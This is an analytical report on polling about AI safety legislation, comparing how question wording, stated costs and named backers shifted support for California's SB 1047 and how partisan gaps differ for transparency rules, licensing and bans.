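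It can be hard to tell whether a company has punished someone for raising a concern. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns, and she denies the misconduct it cited. Under the federal bill, a whistleblower would only have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal, which would make real retaliation easier to prove but also make weak cases easier to bring.

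No published poll appears to have tested these three objections separately. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 national poll presented only one argument against the federal bill, so it cannot show which concerns matter most to voters.

The Institute's 2024 California poll offers a hint about how voters view trade secrets. When asked whether companies should be able to redact information from the safety plans that SB 1047 would have made them publish, 51% said no and 25% said yes. Voters were more divided on this public disclosure than on whistleblower protections, where they preferred broad ones by 69% to 17%. The trade-secret objection would probably matter less to them for whistleblower laws than it did for published plans if they knew that these laws mainly protect confidential reports to officials and managers.

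## How far does support depend on the wording and on stated costs?

Support for an AI safety law can fall from a large majority to a minority when a pollster describes only its costs. In early August 2024, 65% of California voters supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. A few days later, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found 28% in support and 46% opposed. His firm, Bold Decision, had told respondents about a new state agency, fines on startups and companies leaving California, but not about any danger the bill addressed. When pollsters gave arguments on both sides, supporters usually outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

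Polls on SB 1047 are the best evidence on wording, because supporters and opponents of the bill both polled on it within about four months and described it very differently. These polls do not measure support for disclosure or incident reporting, since SB 1047 was a stronger bill than its successor, SB 53.

### What each pollster told respondents

For the first of these polls, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters from the state's voter file in May, by telephone and online. The firm described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. Respondents heard no costs or objections. The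 proposal was supported by 77% of them, including 55% who supported it strongly. After the firm gave more detail about the bill's main provisions, support rose to 82%.

In September, YouGov gave 1,136 registered voters nationwide almost the same description, adding that the legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national effects. According to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), 80% wanted Governor Newsom to sign it. The result is weak evidence of Californians' views, since a voter in Ohio loses nothing if an AI company leaves California.

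The July poll in the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave respondents arguments from both sides. Supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create red tape and push companies out of the state. They also said it would be hardest on small developers and on open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure.

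Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters between 9 and 12 August. It told them that SB 1047 would create an agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such rules would drive away investment and jobs. In fact, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford.

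The question just before this one may also have lowered support. It included the claim that AI could create up to 11 million jobs within five years in California, which has roughly 18 million jobs in total. Rosenblatt's summary states that voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and the economy, but none of the published questions asked whether they had that concern, and the question on SB 1047 had suggested it to them.

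In September, the AI Policy Institute ran another poll, using questions it had agreed on with a critic of the bill. The results are in its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The table compares the poll's main question with three others.

| What respondents heard | David Binder Research, May | AI Policy Institute, July | AI Policy Institute and a critic, September | Rosenblatt, August |
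|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harms | Power grid, financial system, biological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None |
| Supporters' arguments | Implied by the description | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opponents' arguments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New state agency | No | No | Yes, a board | Yes |
| Penalties | Attorney General could hold companies accountable | Liability for catastrophic harm | Attorney General could sue | Heavy fines on small startups |
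| Companies leaving California | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Support | 77% | 59% | 62% | 28% |
| Opposition | Not published | 20% | 25% | 46% |

The pollsters used different samples and dates as well as different words, so the table can't isolate the effect of wording. But it does make some explanations for Bold Decision's result less likely. A majority supported the bill both in July, when the question included a warning that companies might leave, and in September, when the question mentioned a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. When the AI Policy Institute asked in July about a new state division to oversee developers, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it.

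Bold Decision's poll was the only one that mentioned heavy fines on startups and the only one that left out the dangers. The omission probably had a large effect, since respondents had heard several reasons to oppose the bill and none to support it. The polls can't show how much of the drop came from the omission and how much from the fines. Even with this wording, 54% of respondents did not oppose the bill, including 26% who chose "neutral".

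### How much do opposing arguments cost?

In the July poll, 59% of respondents supported the bill after hearing both sides, while 74% of the same people supported requiring "safety measures for advanced AI models" when the Institute asked about that part of the bill without giving any arguments. The 15-point difference may understate the effect of the arguments, because respondents had already heard the opponents' case when they reached the second question. It may also reflect dislike of other parts of the bill.

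Support fell more among Republicans, from 66% to 44%, than among Democrats, from 83% to 71%. The partisan gap was 17 points for safety measures alone and 27 points for the bill with arguments. In David Binder Research's poll, which presented no objections, the gap was 9 points. A small partisan gap in a one-sided poll may widen during a public debate.

However, Republican support for the bill was 57% in the AI Policy Institute's August poll, compared with 44% in July. Each poll had a margin of error of about 5 points for the whole sample and a much wider one for Republicans alone, so chance could explain the difference. The July figure may have been unusually low.

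Total support also rose between those two polls, from 59% to 65%, but so did opposition, from 20% to 25%, as the share who were unsure fell by more than half. Among people with an opinion, support was 75% in July (59 / 79) and 72% in August (65 / 90), so the rise in total support does not mean that voters had come to like the bill more. The same calculation gives 71% for the September poll that the Institute designed with a critic, but only 38% for Bold Decision's poll.

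### Who paid for the polls?

Economic Security Project Action commissioned the YouGov poll and was one of the bill's sponsors, California's term for formal backers. A California State Senate press release also lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. David Binder Research did not name a client in its memo. Economic Security Project Action later cited the firm's results and used nearly the same wording in its own poll, so a sponsor may well have paid for the David Binder Research poll, but this is a guess.

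The AI Policy Institute ran its own polls. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped to publicise the July results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Campaigners stressed that 64% of voters who worked in technology supported SB1047 and 17% opposed it (AI Policy Institute, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*).

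Bold Decision's memo does not name a client either. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed SB 1047, promoted the poll just before the legislature's final votes, at first without publishing the full results. Polling on SB 1047 therefore allows a comparison that the national polls do not, and the poll that opponents promoted had a very different result.

A poll by a university with no apparent stake in the bill came much closer to the supporters' figures. USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, reports that 56.9% of California voters supported SB 1047 and 14.7% opposed it. The article describes the bill as requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt safety measures. More than a quarter of respondents took neither side, which helps explain why support was 20 points lower than in David Binder Research's poll. Among those who took a side, 79% were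 in favour.

In another poll, the Latino Community Foundation found 75% support for the bill among the state's Latino voters, according to Economic Security Project Action.

### The poll that a supporter and a critic designed together

The AI Policy Institute's earlier polls had drawn criticism for their wording. For its September poll of 1,018 likely voters, its director, Daniel Colson, developed the questions with the critic Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center.

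The main question named the bill and listed safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then gave opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, followed by supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents supported the bill by 62% to 25%, with majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) in favour.

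This question is the fairest in the set because each side could remove wording that favoured the other. It also described in neutral language the parts of the bill most likely to bother respondents, including the audits and the new board. Its weaknesses are that the supporters' argument came last and that the opposing argument, about concentration of power, may worry ordinary voters less than losing jobs to another state. Ball presumably chose that argument because he thought it was the soundest, but a campaign would use whichever one changed the most minds.

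Two later questions put the bill under more pressure:

| What respondents considered | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the bill and a short argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| More arguments, including that the state should regulate current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Arguments with well-known backers and critics | 48% | 33% | 19% |

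The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15. Some of the fall may come from a change in the question, because the first question asked about the bill and the others asked which side respondents agreed with. A person can dislike both sides' arguments and still want the bill. But the decline suggests that much of the support was weak, and that some people who left the supporters' side did not join the opponents.

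The critics named in the final question included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, while the backers included Elon Musk. Agreement with the supporters was 50% among Democrats, 18 points below their support for the bill in the first question, and 47% among Republicans, 6 points below theirs. The partisan gap shrank from 15 points to 3. The names seem to have influenced voters somewhat, so support for a disclosure law could depend partly on which politicians oppose it.

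Wording also changed the answers on whether states should act. Bold Decision asked whether the federal or state level was best for AI policy, and voters chose the federal level by 51% to 25%. When Colson and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did not act, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate. Both results may be accurate, since someone can prefer a federal law but still want a state law if there is no federal one.

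### Surveys that attach a price to safety rules

The SB 1047 polls mostly presented costs as one side's claims. In other surveys, respondents had to assume a cost and then say whether they still wanted the rule.

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, designed its spring 2026 national survey around such trade-offs. It first asked people to rate 20 principles for a good future with AI, then attached costs to some of them, and then made people choose between principles that might conflict. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 87% still considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% considered verification important "even if it slows innovation". Support was nearly the same as when no costs were stated.

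The forced choices were much closer. International coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, beat keeping full US control by 49% to 41%. Shared decision-making about AI beat leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. Child safety was the top priority, with 90% calling it very important, but agreement on the principle did not extend to the rules. Fathom reports that people were split between requiring checks before a product's launch and allowing faster launches with monitoring afterwards.

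That split may be good news for supporters of incident reporting, which doesn't delay a launch. People who dislike checks before release could still want companies to report what goes wrong later, but Fathom did not ask about this.

Fathom's respondents were not especially hostile to AI. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), nearly two-thirds used it at least weekly, and 40% said they were excited, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which says it takes no money from AI companies, but it recommends giving independent experts a greater role in overseeing AI.

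Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reports that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that people will accept a drawback, because most respondents already wanted slower development. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% said they should slow down, and 23% chose neither. So at most 23% of adults can have supported the standards without already wanting slower development.

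Fathom's question about slowing innovation has the same problem, because 83% of its respondents supported slowing the development of AGI until people understood the risks better. A harder test would name a cost that hardly anyone wants, such as higher prices, lost jobs or China taking the lead in AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal notes that the results do not show how people ranked this against safety. The Massachusetts question, on which 78% were more worried about unregulated AI than about slower innovation, did not require respondents to give anything up either.

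A 2025 survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, presented respondents with the argument that regulation could harm innovation. They were receptive to it, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals (CISSM, 2025). The proposal closest to a disclosure law would require companies to tell the government about their training methods on request, and 74% supported it.

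### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

When a pollster asks about safety and innovation separately, people can easily say they value both. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

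The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers described each proposal for regulating AI by its purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), its authors (government authorities or technology firms) and its level (national or international). These features allow eight different proposals.
2. A computer picked two different proposals at random and showed them side by side.
3. The respondent chose one and rated both on a seven-point scale.
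4. Each respondent did this nine times, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.
5. The researchers calculated how much more often people chose proposals with one feature than with its alternative.

With random selection, safety proposals and innovation proposals have the same mix of other features on average, so if people choose the safety proposals more often, the stated purpose must be the reason. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

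| Change in the proposal | All seven countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.5 | +16.8 |
| Technology firms instead of government | −2.9 | −2.8 |
| International instead of national | +2.9 | +0.4 (could be chance) |

The effect of safety was largest in the United Kingdom (22 points) and Germany (21 points). In China it was about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The US effect has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

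These figures understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in three-sevenths of the pairs, so the purpose could not affect the choice. If *e* is the effect and *p* is the share who choose safety when the two proposals have different purposes, then

*e* = (4/7) × (2*p* − 1), so *p* = 0.5 + (7/8) × *e*.

For the United States, *e* is 0.168 and *p* is about 0.65, so Americans chose safety over innovation by about 65% to 35% when they had to pick one. By the same calculation, they favored government over technology firms by only about 52% to 48%.

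The 65% is well below the 81% who put safety before innovation in the Quinnipiac poll, partly because other features also influenced people's choices. Many people were also not reading carefully, and inattentive answers pull the result towards 50%. Among the Americans, 43.5% failed a demanding attention check, although Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among people who passed.

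The purpose of the rules mattered about six times as much to Americans as who wrote them. Under a disclosure law, the government imposes the duty and the company writes the safety plan. Americans only weakly preferred rules written by government, which suggests that this arrangement need not put many voters off. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not test any specific duty, and respondents were thinking about workplaces, policing and warfare, not the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

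### How much support would a disclosure law keep?

Few of these results concern transparency measures. The table shows what each survey tested, along with three earlier findings that are closer to the subject.

| Survey | What it tested | Cost or objection | Result | Transparency measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2026 | Verification of AI | Slower innovation | 86% say important | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% support | No |
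| Lundgren and Tallberg, US results, 2025 | Purpose of regulation | Choice between safety and innovation | About 65% to 35% for safety | No |
| University of Maryland, 2025 | Telling government about training on request | Arguments on both sides | 74% support | Partly |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Federal whistleblower bill | Arguments on both sides | 69% support | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute, August 2024 | No redactions in published safety plans | Arguments on both sides | 51% to 25% in favour | Yes, in a strict form |

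In Massachusetts, 86% supported making companies explain publicly how they handle major risks. Opposing arguments may have lowered support for SB 1047 by about 15 points in the July 2024 poll. The same drop would put support for a disclosure law at 71%, close to the 74% and 69% in the table. As a rough estimate, around 70% of voters would probably support a disclosure law if the poll question included fair arguments from both sides.

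An organised campaign could reduce support further. In the poll that Colson and Ball designed, support fell by another 14 points after the poll added further arguments and well-known names. A similar fall would leave a disclosure law with about 57% support. This estimate is speculative because it combines polls from different years and states, and the effects of successive arguments may not simply add together.

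A disclosure law should be harder to attack than SB 1047 in some ways. California's disclosure law fines only large developers, so a warning about ruinous fines on startups would be false. It also lets companies release a model that hasn't passed a safety test. But opponents could say published plans reveal trade secrets or help criminals. They could also call the law pointless paperwork, which might appeal to voters who want stricter rules.

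Bold Decision's 28% shows what might happen among voters who hear only the opponents' case. There could be many such voters, since most voters know little about these laws. The figure is a poor forecast for any real campaign in which supporters can reply.

### An experiment that would measure it

A split-sample experiment would avoid most of this guesswork. The pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so differences in their answers come from the wording and not from the date or the kind of people interviewed.

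In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which used some split samples, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded questions. Those questions also covered different policies, so the range does not isolate the effect of wording. The poll's questions on data centres give a cleaner comparison because they worded the ban the same way both times. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and other protections.

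A survey on a disclosure law should give every respondent the same neutral description of a duty to publish a safety plan, and a "not sure" option. One quarter of respondents would read nothing else, one quarter would also read the supporters' case, one quarter the opponents' case, and one quarter both. Comparing the half who read the opponents' case with the half who did not would show how much it lowers support on average. Comparing those who read only the opponents' case with those who read both would show how much of the lost support the supporters' case could restore.

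The sample would need to be larger than in most of these polls. If support is near 70% and weighting gives a design effect of 1.8, as in Massachusetts, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of *n* people each is

1.96 × √(1.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 2 / *n*).

A margin of 5 points requires about 1,160 people in each half, or 2,320 in total. Comparing two of the quarters with the same precision would require about 4,640 in total.

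The pollster could also describe a licensing law to half of the respondents, to test whether disclosure loses less support than licensing when people hear arguments against each law. This compares two drops in support, so it takes about 9,300 respondents to get a 5-point margin. Few advocacy groups would pay for a poll that large, but Anthropic has already commissioned one with nearly 52,000 respondents.

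Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would each need a separate version because the objections to them differ. Opponents of the law should write the case against it, with a check for accuracy, because supporters would be tempted to choose weak arguments.

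## Is support for transparency broader and less partisan than support for licensing or bans?

More Americans support transparency measures than support bans on powerful AI, but transparency is not reliably more popular than licensing. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 89% of adults supported making companies publish safety-test results, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system. The order was reversed in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, where 79% supported a compulsory government test and 74% supported making companies tell the government about training. Democrats and Republicans were within three points of each other on all four measures. In recent polls the parties differ more on bans, by up to 17 points, but the gap depends heavily on how pollsters describe a ban and what alternative they offer.

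### Why separate polls are a poor guide

In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% were in favour. That is close to the 69% of likely voters who supported the federal whistleblower bill in the AI Policy Institute's poll three months earlier, but 21 points below the 89% support Verasight found for publishing test results. The polls used different samples, dates and answer options, and only some gave respondents an argument against the policy.

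Asking the same people about several policies removes differences in sample and date, but not necessarily in wording. The AI Policy Institute asked its 1,007 respondents about formal government review of advanced models in two ways. When asked whether they supported or opposed it, 65% were in favour, and support was two points higher among Republicans than Democrats. When asked to choose between formal review and "light-touch oversight", 68% chose review, and support was 12 points higher among Democrats. The first question included the detail that White House officials were considering the idea, which may have reassured Republicans and put off some Democrats, while the second referred only to "officials".

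The Institute's whistleblower question also called the bill "bipartisan" and named a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, which may have helped keep the partisan gap small.

Verasight ran an experiment to test how naming a proposal's sponsor affects support. It told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told the rest only that "a Senator" had proposed it. Support among Republicans was 59% without his name and 48% with it. That 11-point difference is as large as most of the partisan gaps in polls on AI rules.

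Chance is a further problem, because comparing two partisan gaps involves four percentages. Let *s* be the share of people in each party who support one policy but not the other, *f* the design effect, and *D* and *R* the numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is then roughly

1.96 × √(*f* × *s* × (1/*D* + 1/*R*)).

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, and the poll's reported margin of error implies a design effect of about 1.85. If 30% of people in each party give different answers to two questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two partisan gaps is about 11 points. Two policies with measured gaps of two and ten points could therefore be equally partisan, even though the same people judged both.

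### Eighteen proposals in one small survey

In March 2025, Short and Casper surveyed 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York for *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025). They asked how much each person supported 18 specific proposals for regulating AI, far more than most pollsters put to the same people. Seventeen of the proposals had majority support. Overall, 75% of responses were supportive, with 80% among liberal-leaning respondents and 67% among conservative-leaning ones.

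Support was highest for content labelling, at 91%, and lowest for slowing the overall pace of AI development, at 38%. If slowing was the one proposal without a majority, the other 17 averaged about 77% ((18 × 75 − 38) / 17). Labelling is a kind of disclosure, but people learn from it whether AI made something, not whether a company's model is dangerous. The gap between labelling and slowing is consistent with people preferring information to restrictions, but it is only indirect evidence of support for disclosing safety plans or reporting incidents.

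The 13-point ideological gap is an average across all the proposals, so it does not show whether liberals and conservatives were closer on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection than on licensing. The sample of 300 is probably too small to settle that question anyway. If every respondent leaned one way or the other, the averages imply about 185 liberals and 115 conservatives. If 30% of respondents answered differently on two proposals, the ideological gaps on those proposals would have to differ by about 13 points, ignoring weighting, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

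The respondents were also all working adults from three states that usually vote Democratic, and the conservatives among them may differ from conservatives in Texas or Ohio. Giving the two sides equal weight would barely change the overall average, to 73.5%, and would not make either side typical of the country.

National surveys also suggest that slowing AI may be more popular than the 38% figure implies. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by a consumer advocacy group, cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults in a Gallup survey wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Many people may accept slower progress in exchange for safety without wanting it for its own sake. Respondents'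 tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised the Ipsos figure.

### Transparency compared with licensing

Pollsters rarely ask about licensing in the strict sense. They ask instead about tests, reviews or a power to block a release, and often don't make clear what would happen to a model that did badly.

Verasight's survey has the best comparison for the most powerful systems, because its three policy questions had the same format and none included an argument. Support was eight points higher for publishing test results than for a federal power to block risky systems. Only 11% of respondents opposed publication and 19% opposed the blocking power, so at most 30% can have supported one and not the other. The margin of error on the eight-point difference is therefore at most about three points. Strong support was 55% for publication and 45% for the blocking power.

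Still, most people who supported disclosure also supported the blocking power. Since 89% of respondents supported disclosure and 81% the blocking power, at least 70% must have supported both, or nearly four-fifths of those who supported disclosure. The partisan gap was two points for disclosure and three for the blocking power, so the extra support for disclosure did not come mainly from one party.

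The power to block in Verasight's question is weaker than licensing in one respect, because a company could presumably release a model without prior approval unless the government found a risk and blocked it. Some people who accept that power might reject a requirement to get approval first.

In the University of Maryland's survey, 79% supported a compulsory government test, which is closer to a licence. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) also reports 78% support for letting the government audit programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems.

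Support for the testing proposal was five points higher than support for the disclosure proposal. The difference is probably real, because its margin of error is at most about four points, and it is evidence against the general claim that people prefer transparency to licensing. But the disclosure proposal covered training data, which may interest people less than safety results or accidents. People might also want officials to test software that decides who gets a loan without wanting them to approve every new chatbot.

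In this survey, Republicans supported all three measures slightly more than Democrats did, by three points for the test, four for audits and one for disclosure. If Republicans disliked licensing much more than disclosure, their lead on the test and audits should have been smaller. Hearing arguments for the proposals may have raised support, but every respondent also heard the arguments against them.

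The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found little difference in overall support or partisanship. Support was 69% for the whistleblower bill, 71% for mandatory safety tests and 65% for formal review, and differences that small could be due to chance. The partisan gaps were −2, 0 and −2 points, respectively.

An earlier poll by the Institute asked more directly about approval before release. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in January 2025, 74% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured safety mandates and a pre-deployment approval system. The result combines two policies, so it does not show how many wanted the approval system itself, but it gives no sign of a partisan divide over licensing.

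### Who would do the regulating?

Licensing requires an authority to issue licences, which might bother people who distrust the government. But in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll published in October 2026, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to McClellan's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) in the trade publication MediaPost. The word "bipartisan" removes one of the main reasons a voter might object, which is that the other party could control the agency. In an August 2023 poll cited by Public Citizen, 56% supported a federal agency. The polls asked different questions three years apart, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

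An agency also might not issue licenses. It might only collect the safety plans and incident reports that transparency laws require, as New York's new office will. Support for an agency is therefore compatible with either transparency rules or licensing.

Polling on the federal office that tests AI models is the clearest evidence that views of an agency can become less partisan. In January 2025, Transformer described a significant partisan difference over establishing the US AI Safety Institute in law, with 56% support overall and 63% among Democrats. By June 2026 the office had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the AI Policy Institute found 64% support for establishing it in law, including 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. The office's name, the administration and probably the question wording had all changed, so it is unclear which change narrowed the gap.

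Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also want the government to have the final say over AI safety. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans held this view. Among all adults, 49% chose the government, 15% chose AI companies, and about a third were unsure, so the 81% support for a blocking power may be less settled than it appears.

People do not necessarily want politicians or officials to make decisions about AI alone. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 adults who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, all ahead of technology companies. RAND Corporation researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle also surveyed 2,000 adults and found that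 Americans very strongly favour monitoring AI. Transparency and licensing both involve monitoring, so neither finding shows which people prefer.

### Pauses and bans

"Ban" covers several policies. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid superintelligent AI and temporarily pause other advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. Data for Progress asked about both parts together, so a voter who wanted a pause but not a permanent ban had to accept or reject the whole proposal. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, a gap of nine points.

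A permanent ban has much less support when people can choose a conditional one. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% thought nobody should ever develop "Superhuman AI". About another 34% wanted it developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Both groups might support the Sanders bill, but most of the second group would presumably accept the technology being built eventually.

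Temporary pauses have more support. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% favoured pausing the development of systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Strong support was 36%, 19 points lower than for disclosure in the firm's 2026 survey. Part of that gap arises because only the pause question offered a "not sure" option, which 17% chose. Excluding them, strong support for the pause was about 43%, still 12 points lower than for disclosure.

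The Future of Life Institute reports that in Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% of people supported an immediate pause until AI was proved safe, while 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and about as many wanted rules like those for medicines, with extensive testing before release. The pause was among the three most popular approaches for women, people without a degree and households earning under $50,000, but not for Democrats, Republicans or independents.

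Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, probably raised support for several of these approaches. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was their most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both. Surveys can detect acquiescence by including a reversed statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did this for slowing AI by asking whether respondents *opposed* government regulation that slows development. Its three questions on bans had no such check.

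A forced choice is a harder test, and the AI Policy Institute used three of them. One option was "no regulation", the second was mandatory safety and security standards, and the third was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Each question paired two of these:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
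| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban was chosen by 63% of respondents over no regulation and by 21% over standards, so at least 42% chose it over no regulation but not over standards. They seem to have chosen the ban to avoid having no rules. Disclosure was not one of the options, so the poll did not measure how many people would prefer published safety plans to a ban. Transparency measures are also weaker than the standards the question described.

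The first two questions are also the best test of whether bans are more partisan than milder rules, because both offered "no regulation" as the alternative. Standards had the support of 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, a gap of 5 points. The ban had the support of 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, a gap of 17 points. The 12-point difference between those gaps barely exceeds the margin of error.

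The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences in this poll "negligible" and says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls. The parties were 17 points apart on the ban, but the Institute's chart of party differences left that question out. The chart did include the choice between standards and a ban, on which the parties were only five points apart.

The partisan gap on bans may be new. In the Institute's January 2025 poll, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation. By June 2026, support had risen by 26 points among Democrats and 8 points among Republicans. If the earlier poll included about 400 people from each party and the wording was similar in both polls, the change in the gap is a little too large to attribute to chance.

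The wording matters as much as the date. In the Institute's June 2026 survey, 82% of respondents, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is close in substance to a temporary ban, yet the partisan gap was one point. The statement did not use the word "ban" or say that the government would make anything illegal, and its agree-or-disagree format made a positive answer easier.

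International enforcement could widen the partisan gap again. The Sanders bill would direct the United States to seek agreements preventing superintelligence worldwide. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the country to coordinate with others on AI regulation, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently, a gap of roughly 20 points. Yet 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans in the University of Maryland's survey supported a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously. Republicans may object less to a treaty against a specific danger than to international coordination in general.

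### The partisan gaps side by side

The table collects the national results. Comparisons are fairest between rows from the same survey. A dash means no figure is available. The AI Policy Institute's questions did not separate strong from mild support.

| Measure | Poll | Total support | Strong support | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | | | | | | |
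| Publish safety-test results | Verasight, 2026 | 89% | 55% | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Protect AI whistleblowers | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 69% | — | 68% | 70% | −2 |
| Tell government about training | Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 74% | — | 76% | 77% | −1 |
| **Testing, review and licensing** | | | | | | |
| Independent review before release | Verasight, 2026 | 89% | 53% | 91% | 87% | 4 |
| Government power to block release | Verasight, 2026 | 81% | 45% | 83% | 80% | 3 |
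| Mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 71% | — | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Formal review (support or oppose) | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 65% | — | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Formal review instead of light-touch oversight | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 68% | — | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Pass a government test before use | Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 79% | — | 81% | 84% | −3 |
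| Bipartisan agency to regulate AI | Harvard CAPS/Harris, 2026 | 74% | — | — | — | — |
| **Pauses and bans** | | | | | | |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Data for Progress, 2026 | 68% | — | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| Temporary ban instead of no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 63% | — | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Temporary ban instead of standards | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 21% | — | 26% | 18% | 8 |
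| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 82% | — | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Temporary pause until stronger rules exist | Verasight, 2025 | 67% | 36% | — | — | — |

There is reasonable evidence that transparency measures have broader support than bans. The evidence that their support is less partisan is weaker, but the claim is still plausible, since three of the four bans with party figures have partisan gaps of eight points or more and none of the transparency measures does. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the partisan gap was 19 points wider on preferring a ban to no regulation than on the whistleblower bill. Chance would not explain a difference that large, even if 40% of people answered the two questions differently, but the word "bipartisan" in the whistleblower question may account for some of it.

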